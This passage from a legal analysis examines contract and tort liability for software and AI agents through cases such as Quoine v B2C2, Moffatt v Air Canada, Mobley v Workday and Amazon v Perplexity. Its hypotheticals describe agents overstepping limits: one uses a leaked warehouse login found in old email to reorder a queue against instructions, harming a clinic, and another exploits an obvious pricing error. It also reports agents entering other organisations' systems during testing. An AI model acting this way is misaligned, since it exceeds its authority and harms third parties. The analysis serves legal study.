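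The decision is narrower than that sentence, which sounds like a general rule that companies must honour whatever their computers print. It rests on waiver, which occurs when a party who knows the facts intentionally gives up a right. If nobody at State Farm had known about the accident when the notice went out, there could hardly have been a waiver. Bockhorst had also been open about the accident, and the court distinguished his case from earlier ones in which customers had concealed a loss.

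The case is still a useful warning about delay. Suppose a buyer at the purchasing company notices a wrong order, but nobody tells the supplier until the goods arrive five weeks later. The supplier could argue that the company knew about the order and accepted it, and the company could not respond that only its software had agreed.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

On 13 April 2017, the Singapore company Quoine changed some passwords on its cryptocurrency exchange but forgot to update the program that placed its own orders there. That program had provided about 98% of the exchange's market-making, the standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market going. Without it, the available orders dwindled. On 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two traders might be unable to repay the ether (a cryptocurrency) they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them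 at the best price on offer.

Some of the few remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software ran with little supervision. Maxime Boonen, a director who had written most of the software, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when it had too little market data to calculate a price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

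In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 by four judges to one. Quoine's terms made a filled order irreversible. Quoine had stated on its website that it could cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it had not given users enough notice for that statement to become part of the contract.

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, where one party is wrong about a fundamental term and the other takes advantage. In Singapore, the contract is void if the other party actually knew of the mistake. If that party did not know but should have, and behaved unconscionably, a court can set the contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of rules.

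The majority found that nobody had been mistaken about a term. Both sides' programs had worked as intended, and the two traders' only mistake was assuming that the exchange would function properly. It then considered what B2C2 had known, in case there had been a relevant mistake after all.

No person at B2C2 knew about the trades when the software made them, so the majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. The program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input and could do only what he had programmed it to do. The majority therefore asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to profit from that. It would also have considered anything that he, or anyone running the program, learned before the trades.

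The evidence favoured Boonen. He had set the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he had lowered it twice. He thought it unlikely that anyone would accept that price and had not considered in detail how that might happen. At 6:15 the next morning he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the majority thought this showed only what he believed after the trades.

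The email was decisive for the dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term, but he would have let Quoine undo the trades under equity because it could do so without harming B2C2 or anyone else. He wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords", and he thought the court should ask how a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen the trades. Boonen had recognised a breakdown as soon as he saw them, and any other trader would have done the same.

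The majority considered it artificial to imagine people reviewing trades that both sides had left to software. The traders had given up the chance to check the price before each trade. That is a good reason to hold them to a price 5% worse than they hoped for, but a weaker reason to hold them to one 250 times the market rate, which no trader would have agreed to.

Mance's approach has a drawback too, because it makes completed trades less certain. Before Quoine reversed the 13 trades, B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin from them on nine other exchanges. If a court undid the first trade in such a chain, it would have to protect the later buyers.

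### When nobody wrote the plan

Both cases involved software that followed fixed instructions. The trial judge in Quoine expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". An AI agent causes difficulty for the majority's test when it makes a plan that no programmer wrote, whether or not it has a mind.

Suppose a supplier's website lists a €400 office chair at €4 by mistake, and the purchasing agent orders 50. The company pays €200 for chairs worth €20,000. The supplier wants to cancel, which puts the company in B2C2's position.

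It is unclear whose knowledge should count. The engineers who trained the language model have never heard of the supplier. The vendor of the agent wrote general instructions for comparing prices, and Maria, the buyer, asked for 50 chairs "as cheaply as possible". None of them foresaw a pricing error or meant to exploit one. Under the majority's test, the supplier would probably lose.

Suppose the agent's log contains the sentence "This price is probably an error, so order before they correct it," and no one read it before the order went out. If a clerk had written that sentence, the supplier would have strong evidence that the company knew about the mistake. A test that depends on a programmer's state of mind would therefore leave the company better off for having used an agent, and would give it a reason not to read the agent's logs.

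A court could reduce this problem without abandoning the precedents. The majority in Quoine also counted the knowledge of whoever ran the program, so the supplier could rely on what Maria knew if she saw the price before the agent ordered. In Bockhorst, the court treated a person who had information that would lead a prudent person to inquire as having notice of what an easy inquiry would have revealed. A court might extend this rule to a company that ignores its agent's logs for weeks. The rule would be much harder to apply if the agent ordered the chairs two seconds after writing the sentence.

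Mance's test suits AI agents better because it does not require a programmer. A reasonable buyer who saw a €400 chair at €4 would suspect an error, whether a clerk or an agent placed the order. The second condition in Article 8 of the Model Law similarly covers what the other party should have known. While drafting the Model Law, UNCITRAL also considered a separate rule on states of mind. One suggestion was to infer a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances of its deployment, but UNCITRAL left the question to judges.

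Under the official comments on UETA, the intention behind an automated contract comes from the "programing and use of the machine", but Proskauer points out that the two can conflict. For example, a developer might program a shopping tool to favour a partner's shop, while the user wants the best value. The machine's use seems the better guide to whether a contract exists at all, because the purchasing company intended to buy things through its agent, even though it did not intend each order.

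### Tool, legal agent or risk

There are three main theories of why software's actions should bind anyone.

The comments on UETA adopt the theory that software is a tool, and UNCITRAL's guide also calls automated systems tools. A tool has no will of its own, so its user is responsible for the results. The theory is simple, and it lets sellers rely on an order without investigating how the buyer's software works. But it fits less well when the software chooses the supplier, the quantity and the price. A company that gives its agent a vague task has not decided on any of these, so treating the agent's choice as the company's own is a stretch.

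One theory treats the software as a legal agent. In the law of agency, an agent is a person who acts for a principal, such as a sales representative. The principal must honour contracts within the authority it gave the agent, and usually also those within the agent's apparent authority, meaning the authority that the principal led the other side to believe the agent had. The theory therefore easily accounts for limits on what the agent may do. However, software is not a legal person, even if it is called an "AI agent". It cannot agree to act for anyone or owe them duties, and if it exceeds its authority, the other side cannot sue it as they might sue a human agent.

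A court could still borrow the rules on authority without treating software as a person. Mance came close to this in Quoine when he questioned whether the exchange had apparent authority to sell bitcoin that one of the traders did not own. The parties had not argued the point, so he did not decide it.

Under a risk rule, whoever deploys the software bears the risk of what it does, whatever anyone intended. UNCITRAL's guide starts from this principle, and Article 8 of the Model Law makes an exception for unexpected actions that the other party knew or should have known about. The company that deploys an agent chose to use it and can usually limit what it may buy. The objection is that a small company may have little idea how its agent works and no power to change it, but the seller knows even less about the agent. If the agent's vendor is at fault, the company may have a separate claim against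 it, which the Model Law does not affect.

For AI agents, the risk rule with an exception for errors the seller should have noticed seems the best of the three. Courts do not have to find a human intention behind every order, and a seller cannot profit from an order that was plainly a mistake. Courts can reach similar results under the tool theory if they apply the law of mistake generously, so the theories differ less in practice than in their reasoning.

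### A thousand boxes instead of a hundred

Maria asks the purchasing agent for 100 storage boxes at €8 each, or €800. The agent orders 1,000, for €8,000. The company's €1,000 limit is only in the agent's instructions, so no other software blocks the order, and the wholesaler's system accepts it within a second. The company is European, so national contract law would probably apply, and neither UETA nor Quoine would bind the court, but the main arguments would be similar.

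The contract is between the company and the wholesaler. Maria is not a party because she was buying for her employer, and neither is the agent's vendor, which only supplied the software. The company cannot rely on the €1,000 limit because the wholesaler did not know about it. This does not settle whether the bank must refund a payment already sent.

The company has a better argument on mistake than Quoine had, because the quantity is a term of the contract and the agent did not do what Maria asked, whereas both programs in Quoine worked as intended. But the company would normally have to show that the wholesaler knew or should have known about the error. If the company usually buys 100 boxes a month, an order for 1,000 is odd, but it might be moving offices. A price 250 times the market rate or an order for 100,000 boxes would have no such innocent explanation. So the company will probably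 have to take the 1,000 boxes or negotiate a cancellation. It should contact the wholesaler the same day, since the wholesaler may agree to cancel if nothing has shipped yet.

An agreed check on orders could change this result. Suppose the wholesaler has promised to compare the agent's order with the quantity Maria requested, which the company's purchasing software sends separately. The software sends "100", but the wholesaler skips the comparison. If UETA applied, the company could argue that section 10 lets it avoid the order. The official comments give an example with almost the same figures, in which the buyer's system changes an order for 100 widgets to 1,000. The wholesaler could reply that the agent got the number wrong before it sent anything, so there was no error in transmission.

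The company's position is much stronger if the wholesaler knew about the spending limit. Suppose the supply agreement says that the agent may order up to €1,000 at a time and that Maria must confirm anything larger:

| Theory | The wholesaler knew of no limit | The wholesaler knew of the €1,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The company must take 1,000 boxes, unless the law of mistake helps | The supply agreement prevents the larger order from taking effect |
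| Legal agent | The company must take 1,000 boxes if the agent appeared to have authority | The agent had no authority, real or apparent, for the larger order |
| Risk rule with an exception | The company must take 1,000 boxes, unless the wholesaler should have noticed the error | The wholesaler cannot rely on the larger order |

A known limit therefore matters more than the choice of theory, but it does not automatically turn the order into one for 100 boxes. If the company still wants 100 boxes, it may have to place a new order.

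The wholesaler might object that its sales manager knew about the limit but its ordering software had no record of it. A court that followed the reasoning in Bockhorst would probably reject this, because it would treat the manager's knowledge as the wholesaler's. It would still be safer to send the limit with each order in a form the wholesaler's software can read, such as a signed spending mandate.

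The agent could still split a large order into small ones, so the agreement should also set a daily limit and require the wholesaler to hold any order that would push the day's total over it until Maria confirms.

The company also has to make sure that these terms become part of the contract. Quoine had a suitable clause on its website but could not rely on it because it had not given users enough notice. A line at the bottom of the agent's emails might fail for the same reason, so the company should have each regular supplier sign the terms. A supplier that the agent found an hour ago will not have signed them, so the company's own software has to block the order before it goes out. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) may provide standard wording, but the European Law Institute had not yet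 approved the May draft.

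## Who is liable when an agent causes harm or exceeds its instructions

Contract law can settle whether the company must take the 1,000 boxes, but not who pays when an AI agent harms somebody, for example by giving a customer wrong advice or entering a system it should have stayed out of. If a clerk did these things, agency and employment law would mostly determine who pays. Courts and legislators now have to decide how much of that law applies to AI agents.

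### What makes someone a legal agent

The usual US reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers, published in 2006. It isn't a statute, but courts often follow it. Under its definition, principal and agent must agree that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control. Three rules then make the principal answer for what the agent does:

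- *Actual authority* covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by the principal's words and conduct. A buyer whose company allows her to spend €1,000 has actual authority for an €800 order.
- *Apparent authority* depends on what the principal led outsiders to believe. If the company has always paid for the buyer's €5,000 orders, a supplier can rely on the next one, even if the company lowered her limit last week without telling anyone outside.
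- *An employer's liability* covers wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The employer of a van driver who injures a cyclist on a delivery round has to pay. It usually doesn't if the driver had taken the van on holiday.

According to the Restatement's comments, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent because it is not a legal person. The comments treat programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user's position is the same as if other equipment had malfunctioned.

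### What the company loses with the clerk

A human agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty. If a clerk secretly takes €3,000 from a supplier for sending orders its way, the company can claim the money from the clerk, even if the supplier's prices were fair. If an AI purchasing agent favours a supplier because the agent's vendor earns a commission, the company has to look for a duty in its contract with the vendor, or in competition or consumer law, because the software itself owes it no duty.

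Software also has no money to pay damages. Someone injured by a clerk can sue both the clerk and the employer. Losing the claim against the clerk when an agent does the work matters little in practice, because few clerks could pay €100,000 and most claimants go after the employer's insurance anyway.

The more serious loss is to outsiders. To hold an employer liable, a victim has to show that an employee did something wrong, but not that the employer did. If the company used a tool instead, the victim may have to prove that the company was careless in choosing, setting up or monitoring it. A company could then owe less for the same harm because it had replaced an employee with a tool.

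Ayres and Balkin (2024) object to this result in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. Because programs have no intentions for a court to examine, Ayres and Balkin want courts to apply objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done. In *Quoine*, Justice Mance took a similar approach to mistakes.

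### A chatbot's promise about a refund

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to another page on the same site, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

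In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers do not have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

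Moffatt is well known but has limited legal weight, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind any court. Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care, so an airline that could show thorough testing might have had a stronger defence. The chatbot also only gave information. The case is good authority against a company that denies responsibility for its software, but it does not settle whether the company is liable when the software does something the company had forbidden.

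### When the vendor is the employer's agent

Derek Mobley says he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. In a brief quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge.

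Before a hearing in 2024, the judge, Rita Lin, asked the parties who would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold employers a service that rejected every applicant from historically black colleges, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. She was worried about a gap in liability, because the employers might not know about the rejections and the vendor would say that it employed nobody.

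In July 2024 she dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let Mobley proceed on the theory that it was the employers' agent, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024). US discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents. Mobley had alleged that employers delegated rejecting candidates, a traditional part of hiring, to Workday's tools. A company that sells spreadsheets is not an agent in this sense, because the employer still does the screening.

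The ruling fits the Restatement because the agent is Workday, a company, not its software. It also gives applicants a defendant that has money and its own legal duties. In June 2026 the judge went further under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday can be directly liable under that law for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers are also liable.

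No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated. The case has reached this stage:

- In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective claim for age discrimination. More than 15,000 have done so.
- In June 2026 she ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias-testing data, and in July she refused Workday an early appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.
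- On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up the collective and to refuse wider classes, which it says could include millions of people. It argues that the features at issue come from two developers, were trained on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them.
- The hearing on the collective is set for 9 March 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

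If Workday wins that hearing, applicants can still sue individually, though few would find it worthwhile. The ruling on testing data may matter as much, because applicants who cannot see the vendor's tests have to show bias by comparing the people who got through screening with everyone who applied.

The argument about configuration would be stronger for a general-purpose agent than it is for Workday. If the hypothetical company connects its purchasing agent to the recruitment mailbox, contrary to the vendor's documents, the vendor can fairly argue that it never took on any part of the company's hiring.

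### Who enters the website?

A user can give an agent their password for an online shop, but the shop may not want the agent there. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity in advance that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

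Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that in March a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the accounts' owners had given permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, suspended the order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August 2026.

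Perplexity's shopping assistant takes screenshots of what the user's browser shows and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon, so the appeals court held that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. The court also feared that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users of such browsers into criminals.

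The court found that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's site at all. It did not rule that a customer's permission overrides Amazon's ban, and the question is now whether the *user* may enter with an agent. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision, but Eric Goldman, the law professor on whose blog the post appeared, asks what it means for Perplexity's users, whom Amazon might now sue instead.

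Contract claims can lead to substantial remedies. The scraping company hiQ won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn, but a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages against hiQ, as Ropes & Gray notes.

The judgment also covers only one agent design. If an agent runs in a data centre and contacts the shop from there, as many business agents do, its provider may well be the one who gains access. The court expressly left open tort claims and the wider law on AI agents.

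The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request to reconsider its ruling on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon could prove that those servers contact Amazon's servers directly, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis.

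Amazon also began blocking Meta's assistant Muse that weekend. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords.

If the user counts as the one who enters a site, the purchasing company is bound by the terms of every supplier's site its agent logs in to, including terms that forbid agents. Someone therefore has to read those terms before the agent gets a login.

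### California removes one excuse

A California statute would now bar Air Canada's argument. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law doesn't make anyone liable. The claimant still has to prove negligence or some other ground, and the defendant may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame another company. In an agent case, "the AI did it by itself" and "nobody could have foreseen this" will often be the same defence. Courts will have to separate the two, and could sensibly do so by asking what the defendant knew about agents of this kind and how it acted on that knowledge. Arguing only that the agent acted independently would then fail, but evidence of careful testing would count.

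A narrower Connecticut law, SB 5, has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026, according to Mills.

### Product liability in the EU

The EU has instead used the law on defective products. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by its defective product, whether or not it was careless. The directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems, with an exception for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market or into service after that date.

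Suppose a family tells a household agent to cut the heating bill. In January it switches off the heating in their empty holiday home, the pipes freeze, and the water does €18,000 of damage. To hold the agent's maker liable, the family would have to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the damage, but not that the maker was negligent.

The directive leaves the manufacturer little room to argue that it never foresaw such a step. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider its ability to learn or gain new features after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though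 countries can restrict it. This defence will be hard to use for agents because their tendency to reach goals in odd ways is well documented.

*Control after sale* is the largest change for software. Under the old directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It can no longer do so if the defect lies in software, an update or a missing safety update still within its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control, and an agent's vendor normally keeps that ability for years.

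*Later modification* can shift liability. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service counts as its manufacturer. A reseller who gives the household agent a new tool for gas boilers could therefore become liable. If the agent changes substantially through its own continued learning, the recitals treat the changed product as newly released at the time of the change, so the vendor can't easily avoid liability by arguing that the agent has changed since it was sold.

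A claimant can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

Gianmarco Gori, quoted by Soares, points out that manufacturers can defend themselves by arguing that a product left their control against their will. He asks whether a company whose AI system gets out of a test should only have to say that it did not want this, or whether someone should examine what the company did to prevent it. The second approach is better, since the first would most help the laboratories with the weakest security.

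However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. It excludes property that its owner uses exclusively for work, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial losses. The joiner who lost her orders, the rejected job applicants and the company with 1,000 boxes therefore cannot claim under it. The Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to prove fault in other claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025. These claimants must instead rely on data protection, discrimination and contract law, and on each country's rules on negligence.

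### The UK regulators' statement

The directive does not apply in the UK, whose product liability statute dates from 1987, when most products were physical goods. On 30 October 2026 the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators issued a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on personal AI agents, such as those that shop or switch energy suppliers for a household. The regulators set out how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents, what each regulator is already doing, and how they will work together as use grows.

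The statement follows the regulators' March paper, which said that organisations remain responsible for complying with the law when they use agents. The statement helps show what regulators will expect, but it can't determine who compensates whom in a private lawsuit. The regulators' powers over compensation also differ. The competition authority can order a business that breaks consumer law to compensate its customers. The data protection regulator can fine a company, but people seeking compensation for misuse of their data have to go to court. The purchasing company's agent isn't a personal agent, so the statement matters to the company mainly if its customers start sending agents of their own.

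### Who should pay: the user, the deployer or the developer?

When a business puts an agent to work and the agent harms a customer, Moffatt, AB 316 and the tool theory all point to the business as liable. It is much less clear how the loss should then pass from the business to others. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees the main gaps at the companies that develop the models. Many commentators describe the law as empty, which is too bleak for cases of harm to customers. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the question "wide open", and Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, finds no clear answer after the summer's break-ins by agents under test.

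The case for making the user pay is that the user chose the agent, gave it the task and gets the benefit. Calling the user a principal supports this, because principals have long been responsible for what their agents do. But a principal is also expected to choose an agent with care, give it clear instructions, supervise it and dismiss it if it proves unreliable. Someone who asks a shopping agent for groceries can't inspect the model, doesn't see most of the agent's steps, and may not learn that the model has changed. On this argument, treating the user as a principal means holding them liable for failing in duties they have no means of fulfilling.

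An employer pays for a van driver's accident, even if no amount of supervision would have prevented it, because the employer profits from the deliveries and can insure against accidents. The same reasoning supports holding a company liable for an agent that saves it a clerk's salary. It is weak for a private person with a €20 subscription, who has no such savings and probably no insurance for the harm an agent causes.

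*The deployer*, the company that bought the agent, sets its permissions and knows things that nobody else in the chain does. Only the deployer can tell that its mailbox contains old passwords, or that a certain supplier must never get another's price list. But a small firm may not understand its agent or be able to change it, which is also the objection to the risk rule for contracts.

*The developer* can fix a fault once for everybody. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same agent, and the same flaw gives each a one in 1,000 chance per year of a €10,000 accident. The expected loss is €10 a year for each company, so none will investigate. Together they lose €100,000 a year. A developer who could remove the flaw for €50,000 would do so if it had to bear those losses, and might not otherwise. But a model's developer often cannot know what its customers' agents are connected to, and if it had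 to pay for every careless setup, careful customers would bear the cost through higher prices.

Contracts already divide the loss, usually in the vendor's favour. The Future of Privacy Forum lists disclaimers among the ways providers of shopping agents manage their risk, but warns that a court may refuse to enforce one that puts all the risk on the user. A disclaimer also binds only the customer who accepted it, not a bystander, such as a cyclist, whom an agent injures.

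The best starting point seems to be for a business that deploys an agent to compensate the victim, with a right to recover from the vendor or developer the share of the loss their faults caused. The victim then doesn't have to work out which of the three companies made the mistake. When the user is a private individual, the agent's provider should take the deployer's place. This arrangement needs a right of recovery that vendors cannot entirely exclude by contract, and most countries don't have such a right between businesses.

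### Would a duty of loyalty help?

Some scholars would replace part of what is lost without the clerk by imposing a fiduciary duty, the strict duty of loyalty and care that lawyers and trustees owe to the people they serve. The Future of Privacy Forum notes a growing debate over applying such duties to shopping agents. The duty would have to fall on the company that provides the agent, since software cannot owe one. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Benthall and Shekman, outlines a procedure for designing and auditing AI systems to meet fiduciary duties. The designer identifies whose interests the system serves, works out what those interests are, and must then pursue them loyally and carefully.

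A duty of loyalty would go further than existing law. A provider that ranks its own goods first, or charges shops for a place in the results, may already break competition or consumer law. As a fiduciary, the provider would normally need the user's informed consent to take such payments from shops.

An auditor could also roughly test an agent's loyalty by running 1,000 shopping requests twice, once with the commissions in place and once with every shop paying the same. The auditor would then check whether the recommendations change more often than the language model's normal variation would explain.

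The proposed fiduciary duty has two limits. It isn't always obvious whom the agent serves, for instance when an employer pays for it and an employee uses it. More importantly, the duty protects the principal, not outsiders. It addresses an agent that serves someone other than its user, but does little about one that pursues its user's goal by the wrong means. A perfectly loyal purchasing agent might drop the joiner faster, or press harder on a supplier's weaknesses.

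### A login in an old email

Suppose Maria tells the purchasing agent to get 40 boxes of cleaning supplies delivered by Friday, using only suppliers' ordering pages. The earliest delivery on the wholesaler's page is Monday. The agent searches the company's mailbox and finds a three-year-old message in which a wholesaler employee mistakenly included a login for the wholesaler's warehouse system. The login still works, and the agent uses it to move the company's order to the front of the queue.

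The boxes arrive on Friday, but a dental clinic's order was left off the van. The clinic closes for a day and loses €6,000, and the wholesaler spends €4,000 fixing its schedule. Nobody at the company, the vendor or the model's developer had foreseen that this could happen.

If a clerk had done it, the company would very probably be liable. The clerk would have broken an instruction, but in order to get the company its supplies, and an employee who acts for the employer's purposes is usually still within the scope of the job. The wholesaler would not have to show that the company itself did anything wrong.

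When an agent causes harm, a court that follows the tool theory will ask whether the company was careless. The company will say that the sequence of events was unforeseeable. A similar argument failed in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers had left a manhole in Edinburgh unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even though nobody could have expected the explosion that caused them.

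By that reasoning, the wholesaler only needs to show that the company should have foreseen this *kind* of harm. NIST warned in August 2026 that an agent may find a forgotten password and use it, and several developers reported that year that their agents had entered other organisations' systems. A company that gave its agent a browser and years of old email would now have trouble explaining why it had not considered the possibility, though it might have been able to in 2023.

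The loss might then be divided like this:

| Party | Position |
|---|---|
| Clinic | Has no contract with the company, and some legal systems, including England's, seldom allow negligence claims for purely financial loss. Its better claim is against the wholesaler, for late delivery |
| Wholesaler | Claims its own €4,000 and the €6,000 it may owe the clinic, but it sent the password and never changed it |
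| Company | Pays the wholesaler, less a share for the wholesaler's own fault |
| Vendor | Owes the company something if the agent did not work as the contract promised, up to any cap |
| Model developer | Has no contract with the company or the wholesaler, so somebody would have to prove negligence |

If a court accepted the whole €10,000 and put a quarter of the blame on the wholesaler, the company would owe €7,500. If the vendor charges €400 a month and its contract caps claims at a year's fees, the company can recover at most €4,800 from the vendor and would bear the remaining €2,700, even if the vendor was entirely at fault. The Product Liability Directive does not apply, because the claimants are businesses and the losses are financial. In California, AB 316 would stop the company, the vendor and the developer from arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but each could still blame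 the others.

A claim against the developer would depend on the developer's records. Negligence would be a realistic claim if its tests had shown that, when a task is urgent, the model takes passwords it happens to find, and the developer had not told its customers. If it had warned them, that would strengthen the developer's defense and weaken the company's.

Maria's instruction to use only ordering pages would be useful evidence that the company had tried to restrict the agent, and better evidence if software had enforced it. A list of permitted web addresses takes an afternoon to set up. If that list had left out the warehouse system, the agent could have found the login but not used it.
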